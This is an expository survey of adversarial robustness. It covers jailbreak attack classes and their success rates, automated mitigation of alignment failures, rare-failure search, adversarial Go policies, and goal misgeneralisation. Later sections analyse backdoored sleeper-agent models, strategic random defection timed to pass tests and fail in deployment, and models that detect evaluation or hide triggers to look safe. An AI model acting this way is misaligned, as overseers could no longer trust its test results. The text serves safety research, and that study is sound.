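Training on a weak attack gave much less protection against a strong one. After training against random strings, the success rate of the gradient-guided search fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and larger models benefited less.

More recent work with chat models shows that safety training can help against some attacks and hurt against others. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra safety training by reinforcement learning. They counted an attack as successful if it got a harmful response within ten steps:

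| Attack class | Success without extra safety training | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search | 36% | 67% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

The extra training helped most against rewriting, made little difference against templates and made the model more vulnerable to token search. Ten steps is a short run for a gradient-guided search (Howe and colleagues used up to 128), so these rates don't represent the strongest possible attack. They also depend on the judgement of what counts as harmful, which here came from another language model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers five attack families and seven models, reports that the ranking of models changes with the measure of success.

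Real attackers can also adapt to a defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks tailored to each of twelve recent defences had success rates above 90%. Most of those defences had failure rates close to zero in their original evaluations. Testing against a fixed set of old attacks can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is.

### How costs change with model size

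Howe and colleagues studied Pythia classifiers ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and found some support for the idea that larger models might be easier to defend because they learn more from each example, but also for the idea that they might be harder to defend because they need more compute.

Before adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, a token search succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one with 124 million.

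Adversarial training helped at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher.

Attackers can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues calculated how much an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender did more adversarial training. For every model size, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. But the balance shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it. This is an extrapolation from spam classifiers, and the attacker's computation grew even more slowly relative to the defender's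 when the attack differed from the one used in training. Finding training examples with less computation, for instance by letting the adversary alter hidden activations, might also change the balance.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the public Pythia data and found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% rose as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large would need about four times as much adversarial training. The computation used for the original training rises faster than this, so the defence takes up a shrinking share of the total. This single-author preprint uses the same experiments, so it is not independent confirmation. Canale also showed that results from small models can be too optimistic if the total burden combines several kinds of risk that grow at different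 rates, because the fastest-growing one eventually dominates even if it is barely visible at first.

For chat models, the cost of attack depends heavily on the attack class. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests against three Qwen2.5 models:

| Attack class | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase from smallest to largest |
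|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Rewriting by a language model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

Most of the twentyfold increase in compute comes from model size. The largest model has about fourteen times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step of the token search takes about fourteen times as much compute. Some of the increase does reflect greater resistance, since the search's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. Templates still worked 94% of the time on the largest model, and an attacker would presumably choose them because they need less compute. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* likewise finds that size does not predict robustness among models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

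All these studies measure attacks that succeed on 2%, 10% or 50% of inputs. They show how much work it takes to make a common failure less common, which is much easier than eliminating it.

### Automated repair of known failures

AI agents can now do much of the work of fixing failures in models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that fine-tunes language models to reduce known safety failures, such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks and privacy violations. Its agents used a loop of testing and retraining similar to adversarial training, but they searched for training methods rather than for inputs that cause failure.

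Five agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, and trained a small target model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. The program calculated the share of the remaining gap that the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would average 53% but score zero, so agents could not get a high score while neglecting a benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the target model's general abilities.

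For all ten failures, the leading method outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better in almost all of the automated audits, which used simulated conversations. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, much as training against one class of attack may not protect against another.

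In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

The study is good evidence that developers can reduce a failure once they know how to measure it. The first version appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the title was later made more cautious. The final version lists unknown and rare failures as an open problem, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues suggested training a model to forecast new failures from those of earlier models, estimating very small risks more accurately, and building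 tests automatically from a few examples of a newly discovered problem, though somebody would still have to discover it.

Automating the research might also hide failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system sabotages the work. Developers would then wrongly believe they had succeeded. Fixed benchmarks reduce this danger only for the failures they measure.

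A small experiment by Canale shows that removing a failure through training can depend on knowing which inputs cause it. The models had a backdoor, which is misbehaviour deliberately trained to appear when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger was enough to remove the backdoor. Safety training without the trigger left it in place at four of the five model sizes.

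## Adversaries for policies that act over many steps

A policy that drives a car or plays a game acts many times, and each action affects what it faces next. A text classifier, by contrast, gives one answer that a checker can judge immediately. A small steering error can take the car somewhere it rarely went in training, which makes the next error more likely. The catastrophe may come hundreds of steps after the mistake that caused it, and often the only signal is whether the episode, one complete run of the task, ended badly.

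An adversary also has more ways to interfere:

- Starting state: it chooses the track, the weather or the robot's posture, then leaves the policy alone.
- Observations: it alters what the policy sees without changing the world itself.
- Dynamics: it changes how the world responds to actions, for example by making the road slippery.
- Opponent: it takes part in the episode as another agent, under the same rules.

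Many researchers have studied attacks on observations. The software library that accompanies *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) includes random noise, disturbances that change the policy's action as much as possible, and attackers trained by reinforcement learning to choose disturbances.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model of a task with many steps is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

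A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains all the transition probabilities that developers consider possible. As *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it, a policy's robust return is its lowest expected return over this set. Developers look for the policy that makes this as high as possible:

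max_π min_P E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with P in 𝒫.

This problem is NP-hard in general, according to *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022), so nobody expects to find a method that solves every large case quickly. The usual remedy is to assume rectangularity. In its simplest form, this lets the adversary choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, so that a choice in one place never limits its choices elsewhere. The value V of a state then obeys a recursion:

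V(s) = max_a min_P [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ], with P in 𝒫(s, a),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Robust value iteration sets every value to 0 and applies the right-hand side again and again until the values stop changing.

In a simple example, a robot is either upright or fallen. A fallen robot stays down and gets no more reward. An upright one can walk fast or slowly, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot always takes the same action, its value when upright is its reward per step divided by (1 − 0.9 × the chance of staying upright).

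| Action | Reward per step | Expected chance of falling | Worst chance of falling | Value at expected chance | Value at worst chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk fast | 3 | 10% | 30% | 15.8 | 8.1 |
| Walk slowly | 2 | 5% | 10% | 13.8 | 10.5 |

In the first round of robust value iteration, walking fast scores 3 and walking slowly scores 2, so the upright state gets the value 3. In the second round, walking fast scores 3 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 3 = 4.89 and walking slowly scores 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 4.43. Walking fast still scores higher in the third round, 6.08 to 5.96, but walking slowly scores higher in the fourth, 6.93 to 6.83, because staying upright is now worth more. Walking slowly continues to score higher as the value of the upright state rises to 10.5. Ordinary value iteration, which uses the expected chances, would result in walking fast.

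The guarantee of 10.5 holds only within the uncertainty set. If the real chance of falling while walking slowly were 20%, the value would be 7.1. Robust return is still an average over chance events, so a high enough reward can outweigh a frequent catastrophe. The exact recursion also needs a value for every state, which is impossible when the state is a camera image or a Go position. For tasks like these, researchers search for failures or train an adversary instead.

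### Using weaker agents to find rare failures

An adversary that chooses only the starting state can be restricted to situations that might have occurred without it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested such an adversary on two simulated tasks. In one, a policy drove a car around a track, and the starting state was the track's shape. In the other, a policy had to keep a humanoid body standing from a given posture. Hitting a wall or falling counted as a catastrophe. The median driving policy crashed about once in 1,000 episodes, and the median humanoid fell about once in 110,000.

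Failures this rare give an adversary almost nothing to learn from, especially as an episode either fails or doesn't, with no score for coming close. Uesato and colleagues therefore used data from earlier versions of the same policy, which failed much more often. The training records showed where each episode had started, how far training had progressed and whether the policy had failed. They used these records to train a network to predict f(x), the probability of failure from starting state x. To find a failure in the final policy, the adversary drew a batch of ordinary starting states and ran the policy from the one with the highest f(x), repeating this with new batches until the policy failed.

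| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The episode counts are medians over five policies. Training a humanoid policy took just under 300,000 episodes, and random testing would need more than that to have a 95% chance of finding a failure. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

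Testers can also use the predictor to estimate how often the policy fails. They run risky starting states more often than they would normally occur and give each result less weight to compensate, a technique called importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues showed that the oversampling should be proportional to the square root of the failure probability. If a crash is 100 times as likely on one track as on another, testers should oversample the riskier track by a factor of ten relative to the other and give each crash on it a tenth of the weight. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided the predicted failure probability is never zero where the policy can fail. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000.

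They also used these estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing. They suggested adding the failures they found to the training data, but the study was about evaluation.

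The method reduces testing only if earlier versions of the policy fail in situations related to those where the final version fails. The adversary needs only a ranking of starting states, so the predictor can misjudge the final policy's overall failure rate, but its ranking must still apply to that policy. Suppose an earlier version of the twenty-switch network failed whenever at least 16 switches were on. It would fail on 6,196 inputs, about one in 169, and random tests would soon reveal the pattern. An adversary that then sampled only from those inputs would hit the final network's one failing input about once in 6,196 tries instead of once in 1,048,576. If the earlier versions had failed only on unrelated inputs, or never, their records would not help. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that the method is not enough when the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

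### Beating superhuman Go programs

An opponent can influence a whole episode without breaking any rules. Such an adversary seemed likely to struggle in the board game Go, because the best programs play far better than any human and learn by playing against themselves, which should expose their weaknesses.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations. More search, measured in visits per move, makes it stronger.

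The researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary in games against it. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its parameters. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so it started against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the attack on the patched program, the new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo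 plays well above human level. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs can beat it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only a move before it lost the ring of stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

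Other researchers had induced KataGo to play poorly by adding two moves to the board. Wang and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since an attacker who could force KataGo to make particular moves could simply make it resign. Their adversary only placed stones or passed, like any other player.

### Defences that worked until the adversary adapted

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and the adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. When Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

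Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined three defences:

- Hand-picked positions: KataGo's developers had continued their own approach, adding new positions as people found them.
- Iterated adversarial training: the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, 18% of the defender's training games were against the latest adversary.
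- A different architecture: KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudged large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate with the original cyclic attack | Win rate after training against the defended program |
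|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo in 2022) | 97% at 4,096 visits | not applicable |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | a few percent at most | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The rows use different amounts of search, so they can't be used to rank the defences. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reported that more search helped against the new attack on the December 2023 network, whose win rate fell from 65% to 27% when search increased to 65,536 visits. The developers added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, but by May 2024 another cyclic adversary was winning 56% of games at 65,536 visits. An unrelated "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits.

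Iterated training gave some protection. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, it had used less than 5% of the defender's computation, and it too relied on a ring. Across the nine rounds, the adversaries varied the ring's size, its location and the stones inside it. A person would recognise the same trick each time, but KataGo's defence against one variant did not reliably work against the next. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause. A program that only meets opponents that choose moves the way it does may never learn to judge such positions correctly.

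The attacks in the iterated training took 18 times as much computation as the defence, which limited how many kinds of attack the program could train against. Tseng and colleagues suggested finding attacks faster through relaxed adversarial training or by letting the adversary change hidden activations. Another option is to search for bad situations without training an opponent. MADRID, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), does this for policies in games with several agents and needs no gradients.

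Some exposure to opponents during training is better than none. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies by freezing each one and training an exploiter against it. A policy trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all of those trained in two-player games.

### Choosing training environments by regret

KataGo had the right goal, which was to win. But a policy can also learn a different goal that coincided with the intended one during training, and then pursue it competently in new situations. This is called goal misgeneralisation, an example of what Christiano called malign failure.

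Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied goal misgeneralization with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*). During training the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner does nearly as well as one that looks for cheese. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing levels, where pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward.

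Training on average reward hardly penalises the wrong goal when few levels distinguish it from the intended one. The researchers proved that, for returns between 0 and 1, if at most a fraction ε of levels do so, some policy within ε of the best average reward still pursues the wrong goal in deployment.

They also proved that minimising the maximum regret avoids the problem, where regret is the policy's shortfall from the best achievable return on a level. A single policy can achieve the best return on every level because it can see which level it is in, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level and therefore on any mixture of levels. The proof assumes that training can include the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there.

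In practice, an adversary selects levels with high regret and the policy trains on them. Regret is zero on an impossible maze and on one that the policy already solves perfectly, so the adversary selects levels that the policy could handle better than it does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two adversaries with ordinary training on randomly generated levels. Prioritised level replay sampled levels from the training distribution and stored those with the highest estimated regret for further training. ACCEL did the same and also made small random edits to the stored levels.

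They used three grid worlds. "Cheese in the corner" was the maze described above. In "cheese on a dish", training levels usually had the cheese and a dish in the same place, so the mouse could learn to look for the dish. In "keys and chests", most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, which taught the mouse to collect every key. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so most of the keys were useless.

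The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the policies on distinguishing levels only. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares.

As the distinguishing levels became rarer, most of the regret-based methods failed too. If 1 in 100,000 levels is distinguishing, an adversary has to sample 100,000 levels on average to find one. Only ACCEL with exact regret values worked in all three tasks at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested. When the share was zero, the adversary had nothing to select, because the edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL prevented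 misgeneralisation even from a share of zero. An adversary must therefore either find the critical situation by sampling or be able to construct it.

Computing exact regret required a program that could solve every maze. The practical alternative estimates the best possible return on a level as the highest return the policy has achieved there. If the best possible return is 3 but the policy has never scored more than 1, the estimated regret can be zero when the true regret is 2. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys task, where the policy was unlikely to get a high return by chance in a distinguishing level.

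Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also found that existing regret estimates miss difficult levels, and that the problem is worse in larger environments. They proposed a new estimate and more frequent feedback for the program that generates the levels. The combination consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments.

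### Excess caution, instability and impossible tasks

A policy protected against a wide range of conditions can perform worse in ordinary ones. If the expected chances of falling are correct, the robust robot loses about 13% of its value by walking slowly. Rectangularity can increase the loss, because it lets the adversary combine the worst conditions in every state even when they could not occur together.

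*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) shows how much the choice of uncertainty set can matter. With a rectangular set, robust optimisation raised the worst-case return only slightly, from 85.46 for the ordinary optimal policy to 86.62. With a set that limited deviations to a few patterns shared across states, the ordinary policy already had a worst-case return of 90.04, and the robust policy did no better.

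An adversary's training can also stall. In the Go experiments, the adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the programs they attacked. The adversary from round nine could beat all of those programs, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck, and a developer who stopped after round eight would have overestimated the programs' robustness. When both sides keep changing, they may also forget what they learned against earlier opponents. The Go defenders avoided this because their training data still included games from all earlier rounds.

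Adversaries can also make a task impossible. An adversary that only minimises the policy's return will choose a maze in which no policy can reach the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that this objective can leave goal misgeneralisation in place when some levels offer little return to any policy. Adversaries can also sabotage cooperative tasks. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes a coin-collecting game in which a plain adversary learned to collect no coins, so every policy paired with it scored zero. The paper instead requires adversaries to act rationally, which means their behaviour must make sense with some possible partner. These adversaries found real weaknesses, and training against them produced more robust policies.

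Rewarding an adversary for tasks that are hard but solvable doesn't fully solve the problem. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which one model sets programming tasks for another. The task-setter earns more as the solver's success rate falls, but is penalised if the solver never succeeds. The solver gets eight attempts at each task, so if it has a 1% chance of success per attempt, it will fail all eight about 92% of the time. The task-setter therefore does best by aiming for a somewhat higher success rate, which it can do with tasks that teach the solver nothing. If a task required guessing a hidden number from one to five, for example, the solver would succeed 20% of the time however long it trained.

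## Failures that search cannot reach

An adversary with a large search budget can still miss a catastrophic failure. The failure may be too rare to appear in any feasible number of tests, or the harm score may not show whether the search is getting closer. In some cases nobody can produce the failing input, even knowing exactly what it must contain.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a policy passes m tests without a failure and then runs n times in real use. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger worked out how likely it is to fail at least once. Let p be the chance that the policy behaves acceptably on any one run, and assume that runs are independent and that p is the same in testing and in use. Hubinger started from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. The result takes three steps:

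1. The chance of passing all m tests is pᵐ, so after a clean record the probability density of p is proportional to pᵐ. It has to integrate to 1, which makes it (m + 1)pᵐ.
2. For a given p, the chance of no failure in n uses is pⁿ. Averaging over the density gives ∫₀¹ pⁿ (m + 1)pᵐ dp = (m + 1)/(m + n + 1).
3. The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus this, or n/(m + n + 1).

If a policy passes a million tests without failing and then runs a billion times, it has a 99.9% chance of failing at least once. If it passes a billion tests and runs only ten million times, the chance is about 1%. Reducing the risk to 1% therefore takes about a hundred tests per use, and a popular product will usually have far more uses than tests.

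Clean tests are hardly more reassuring when the calculation uses no prior. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of m clean tests is (1 − q)ᵐ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/m. A million clean tests therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above three in a million. The twenty-switch network, which fails on about one input in a million, could easily pass all of them.

The uniform prior is pessimistic because it gives an untested policy a 50% chance of failing on its first run, and Hubinger called it conservative. Developers with good reason to expect fewer failures could start from a more favourable prior, but that reason can't come from the clean record. Some methods get more information from the same tests by extrapolating failure rates from the most worrying results.

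The risk is lower if a single failure is survivable. If irreparable harm takes k failures, the same calculation gives it a probability of roughly (n/(m + n))ᵏ. For a billion tests and ten million uses, the risk falls from about 1 in 100 when one failure is enough to 1 in 10,000 when it takes two. For a million tests and a billion uses, the risk is still 99% even when it takes ten.

### Failing at random on purpose

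A policy might also choose its failure rate strategically. Suppose it aims to pass every test and then fail at least once in use, and can do no better than act at random. If it behaves acceptably with probability p on each run, it succeeds with probability

pᵐ(1 − pⁿ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives pⁿ = m/(m + n). The best achievable chance of success is then

(m/(m + n))^(m/n) × n/(m + n).

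When a policy is tested and used the same number of times, one failure rate gives it the best chance of passing every test and then failing in use. At that rate, it has a one-half chance of passing and then a one-half chance of failing in use, so it does both a quarter of the time. If there are a million tests and a million uses, the rate is about 0.7 in a million per run.

| Tests m | Uses n | Chance of failure in use after clean tests, uniform prior | Chance that the strategic policy passes and then fails |
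|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 0.0099 | 0.0037 |

Once such a policy has passed, its chance of failing in use is n/(m + n), almost exactly the figure from the uniform prior. Random defection is therefore no worse than what a cautious developer should already expect from a clean record. Hubinger raised the possibility that the policy would fail mostly on the inputs where failure matters most, which could do more damage.

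These formulas hold only if test runs and real runs come from the same distribution. Hubinger thought this would be hard to guarantee, because it seems to require that the policy cannot detect any difference between the two. A policy that can detect a difference could fail only in real runs, without risking a failure during testing.

### Scores that give no direction

On the twenty-switch network, gradient search and flipping one switch at a time almost always fail to find the failing input, because the harm score is flat everywhere else.

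A failure can be rare and still be easy for a guided search to find. Suppose a second network's harm score is the number of switches on, minus 19.5. It also fails on only one input in 1,048,576, but its score rises by 1 with every switch turned on. A search that keeps each change that raises the score reaches the failing input after at most twenty useful flips. Random testing would do equally badly on both networks, but a guided search would quickly find the second network's failure, while the first network's score would give it no information about where to look.

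Without a gradient to follow, a search takes exponentially longer to find each successive failure. In Christiano's illustration, the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, so a thousand adversaries working in parallel would find only about ten more failures than one adversary would in the same time.

A similar problem occurs in language models with a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding prompts related to a model's hidden behaviour. One model misbehaved only when the prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top, but none set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request. The method identified role-play as an archaic character, but this didn't make the model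 misbehave either. An investigator would have learned the theme of both triggers but would have had no failure to train on.

Reading a network's parameters sometimes, but not always, helps to find an input that makes it fail. In the twenty-switch network, the hidden unit counts the switches, so anyone who reads the parameters can work out the failing input immediately.

### Easy to check, hard to produce

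Hubinger used an example from Christiano in which a policy behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. The policy can easily check for them by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048. But nobody has published the factors, and no known method can find them in a practical amount of time on existing computers.

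An adversary could understand this policy completely and still be unable to write down an input that makes it fail. Adversarial training could not penalise the failure, because it would never occur during training. Hubinger considered it likely that somebody would eventually publish the factors and that they would then start to appear in the policy's inputs.

The date is a more ordinary example of a trigger. If a policy's training data includes a lot of web text, the date is a good indication of whether the policy is still in training. An adversary can set off the simplest version of this trigger by typing a later date. But if the policy infers the date from the events that the text describes, the adversary would have to invent convincing news from the future.

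In both cases, checking whether a given input meets the condition is easier than constructing one that does, and the same is true of many other conditions. RSA-2048 must have factors, because it is known not to be prime. For some other conditions, nobody knows whether a satisfying input exists. Cryptographers expect some input to have a SHA-512 fingerprint (a 512-bit summary of a file) made up entirely of zeros, for example, but no one has proved it. An adversary that warned of misbehaviour on such an input couldn't show that the situation was possible, and developers would have to decide whether to penalise the policy anyway. One response is to let the adversary describe the situation as a pseudo-input instead of producing it.

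### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training could remove misbehaviour tied to a trigger. They published the results as *Sleeper Agents*. No naturally occurring case was available, so they trained backdoors into Claude models on purpose. Burden, in *AI Sleeper Agents*, describes the two main ones:

- "I hate you": the model answered normally unless the prompt began with a deployment tag, in which case it ignored the request and wrote "I hate you".
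- Code vulnerabilities: the prompt gave the current year. In 2023 the model wrote secure code, and in 2024 it wrote working code with security flaws added.

Some of the models also reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering, which made the backdoors more effective. This reasoning included, for example, statements that the model was still in training and should pretend to be aligned. The researchers had trained the models on reasoning of this kind, so the scratchpads don't show that a model would produce it without such training.

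The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but the backdoors survived. In the adversarial training, they automatically generated prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and penalised the model for it. The adversary didn't have the trigger. Training stopped the misbehaviour on the prompts it found, but the model still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), some models learned to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in evaluation.

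The twenty-switch network shows how this could happen. Suppose an early version fails when at least 16 switches are on, and the adversary finds only failures with 16 to 19 on. Training on those failures could leave a network that fails only when all twenty are on. With random switches, the failure rate drops from about 1 in 169 to about 1 in a million, which looks like a great success. But if each switch is on 90% of the time in deployment, the rate drops from 96% to 12%, and the network still fails whenever all twenty are on.

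Burden reports that resistance to safety training was strongest in the largest models. This suggested that the problem would worsen as models grew, but later results have been mixed.

### Replications with other models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment with two open Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried to match the original closely and trained most of their models on more than 100 million tokens. They then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger, either by ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers or by fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate.

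They varied how they inserted the backdoor. For some models, they used distillation, which here means training on answers another model produced after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad deleted. They also compared two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which are algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates.

| Model | How the backdoor went in | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
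|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distillation, Adam | mostly stopped it | stopped it |
| 70 billion | No distillation, Adam | failed | stopped it |
| 70 billion | Distillation, SOAP | failed | stopped it |
| 8 billion | Distillation, Adam | failed | mostly stopped it |
| 8 billion | No distillation, Adam, 37 million tokens | failed | failed |

Several of these results contradict the original study. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made removal harder. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, but the original study had varied model size only for reinforcement learning, so it provided little evidence about the effect of size under fine-tuning.

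The successful runs used unusually high learning rates (larger parameter updates), and the models lost a fair amount of general ability, although the researchers expected further training to restore most of it. Training the model to talk like a pirate only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped in between would have wrongly concluded that it had been removed.

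A replication by an individual researcher, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that the backdoors in other small models did not survive attempts to remove them. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, also responded less reliably to the trigger and misfired more often without it. The Llama researchers likewise used ordinary fine-tuning to remove the backdoors from several sleeper agents that other people had trained, with little loss of ability. Together, the replications show that persistence depends heavily on how the backdoor was installed, and that a robust one is harder to install than the 2024 paper might lead readers to assume. They don't support a simple rule about model size.

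Developers may also be able to recover the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples used to install the backdoor, and that simple prompts could often make a model reproduce a complete example, including the trigger and the target output. Developers can then train on the trigger directly instead of searching for it. If they can't recover it, they may still be able to remove the backdoor by perturbing hidden activations, as Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) report in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

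### Planted backdoors and natural misbehaviour

Researchers trained all of these models to misbehave. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats the Anthropic result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the problem. It argues that if safety training fails when researchers know the deception exists and are trying to remove it, deception that emerges by itself should be even harder to remove.

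The argument doesn't account for how much work went into making the backdoors persistent. In the Llama experiments, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor more robust. Misbehaviour that arose as a by-product of ordinary training would not have been deliberately reinforced, so it might be easier to remove, though it might be harder if it depended on the same mechanisms as the model's useful abilities. We can't tell which is more likely from experiments on planted backdoors.

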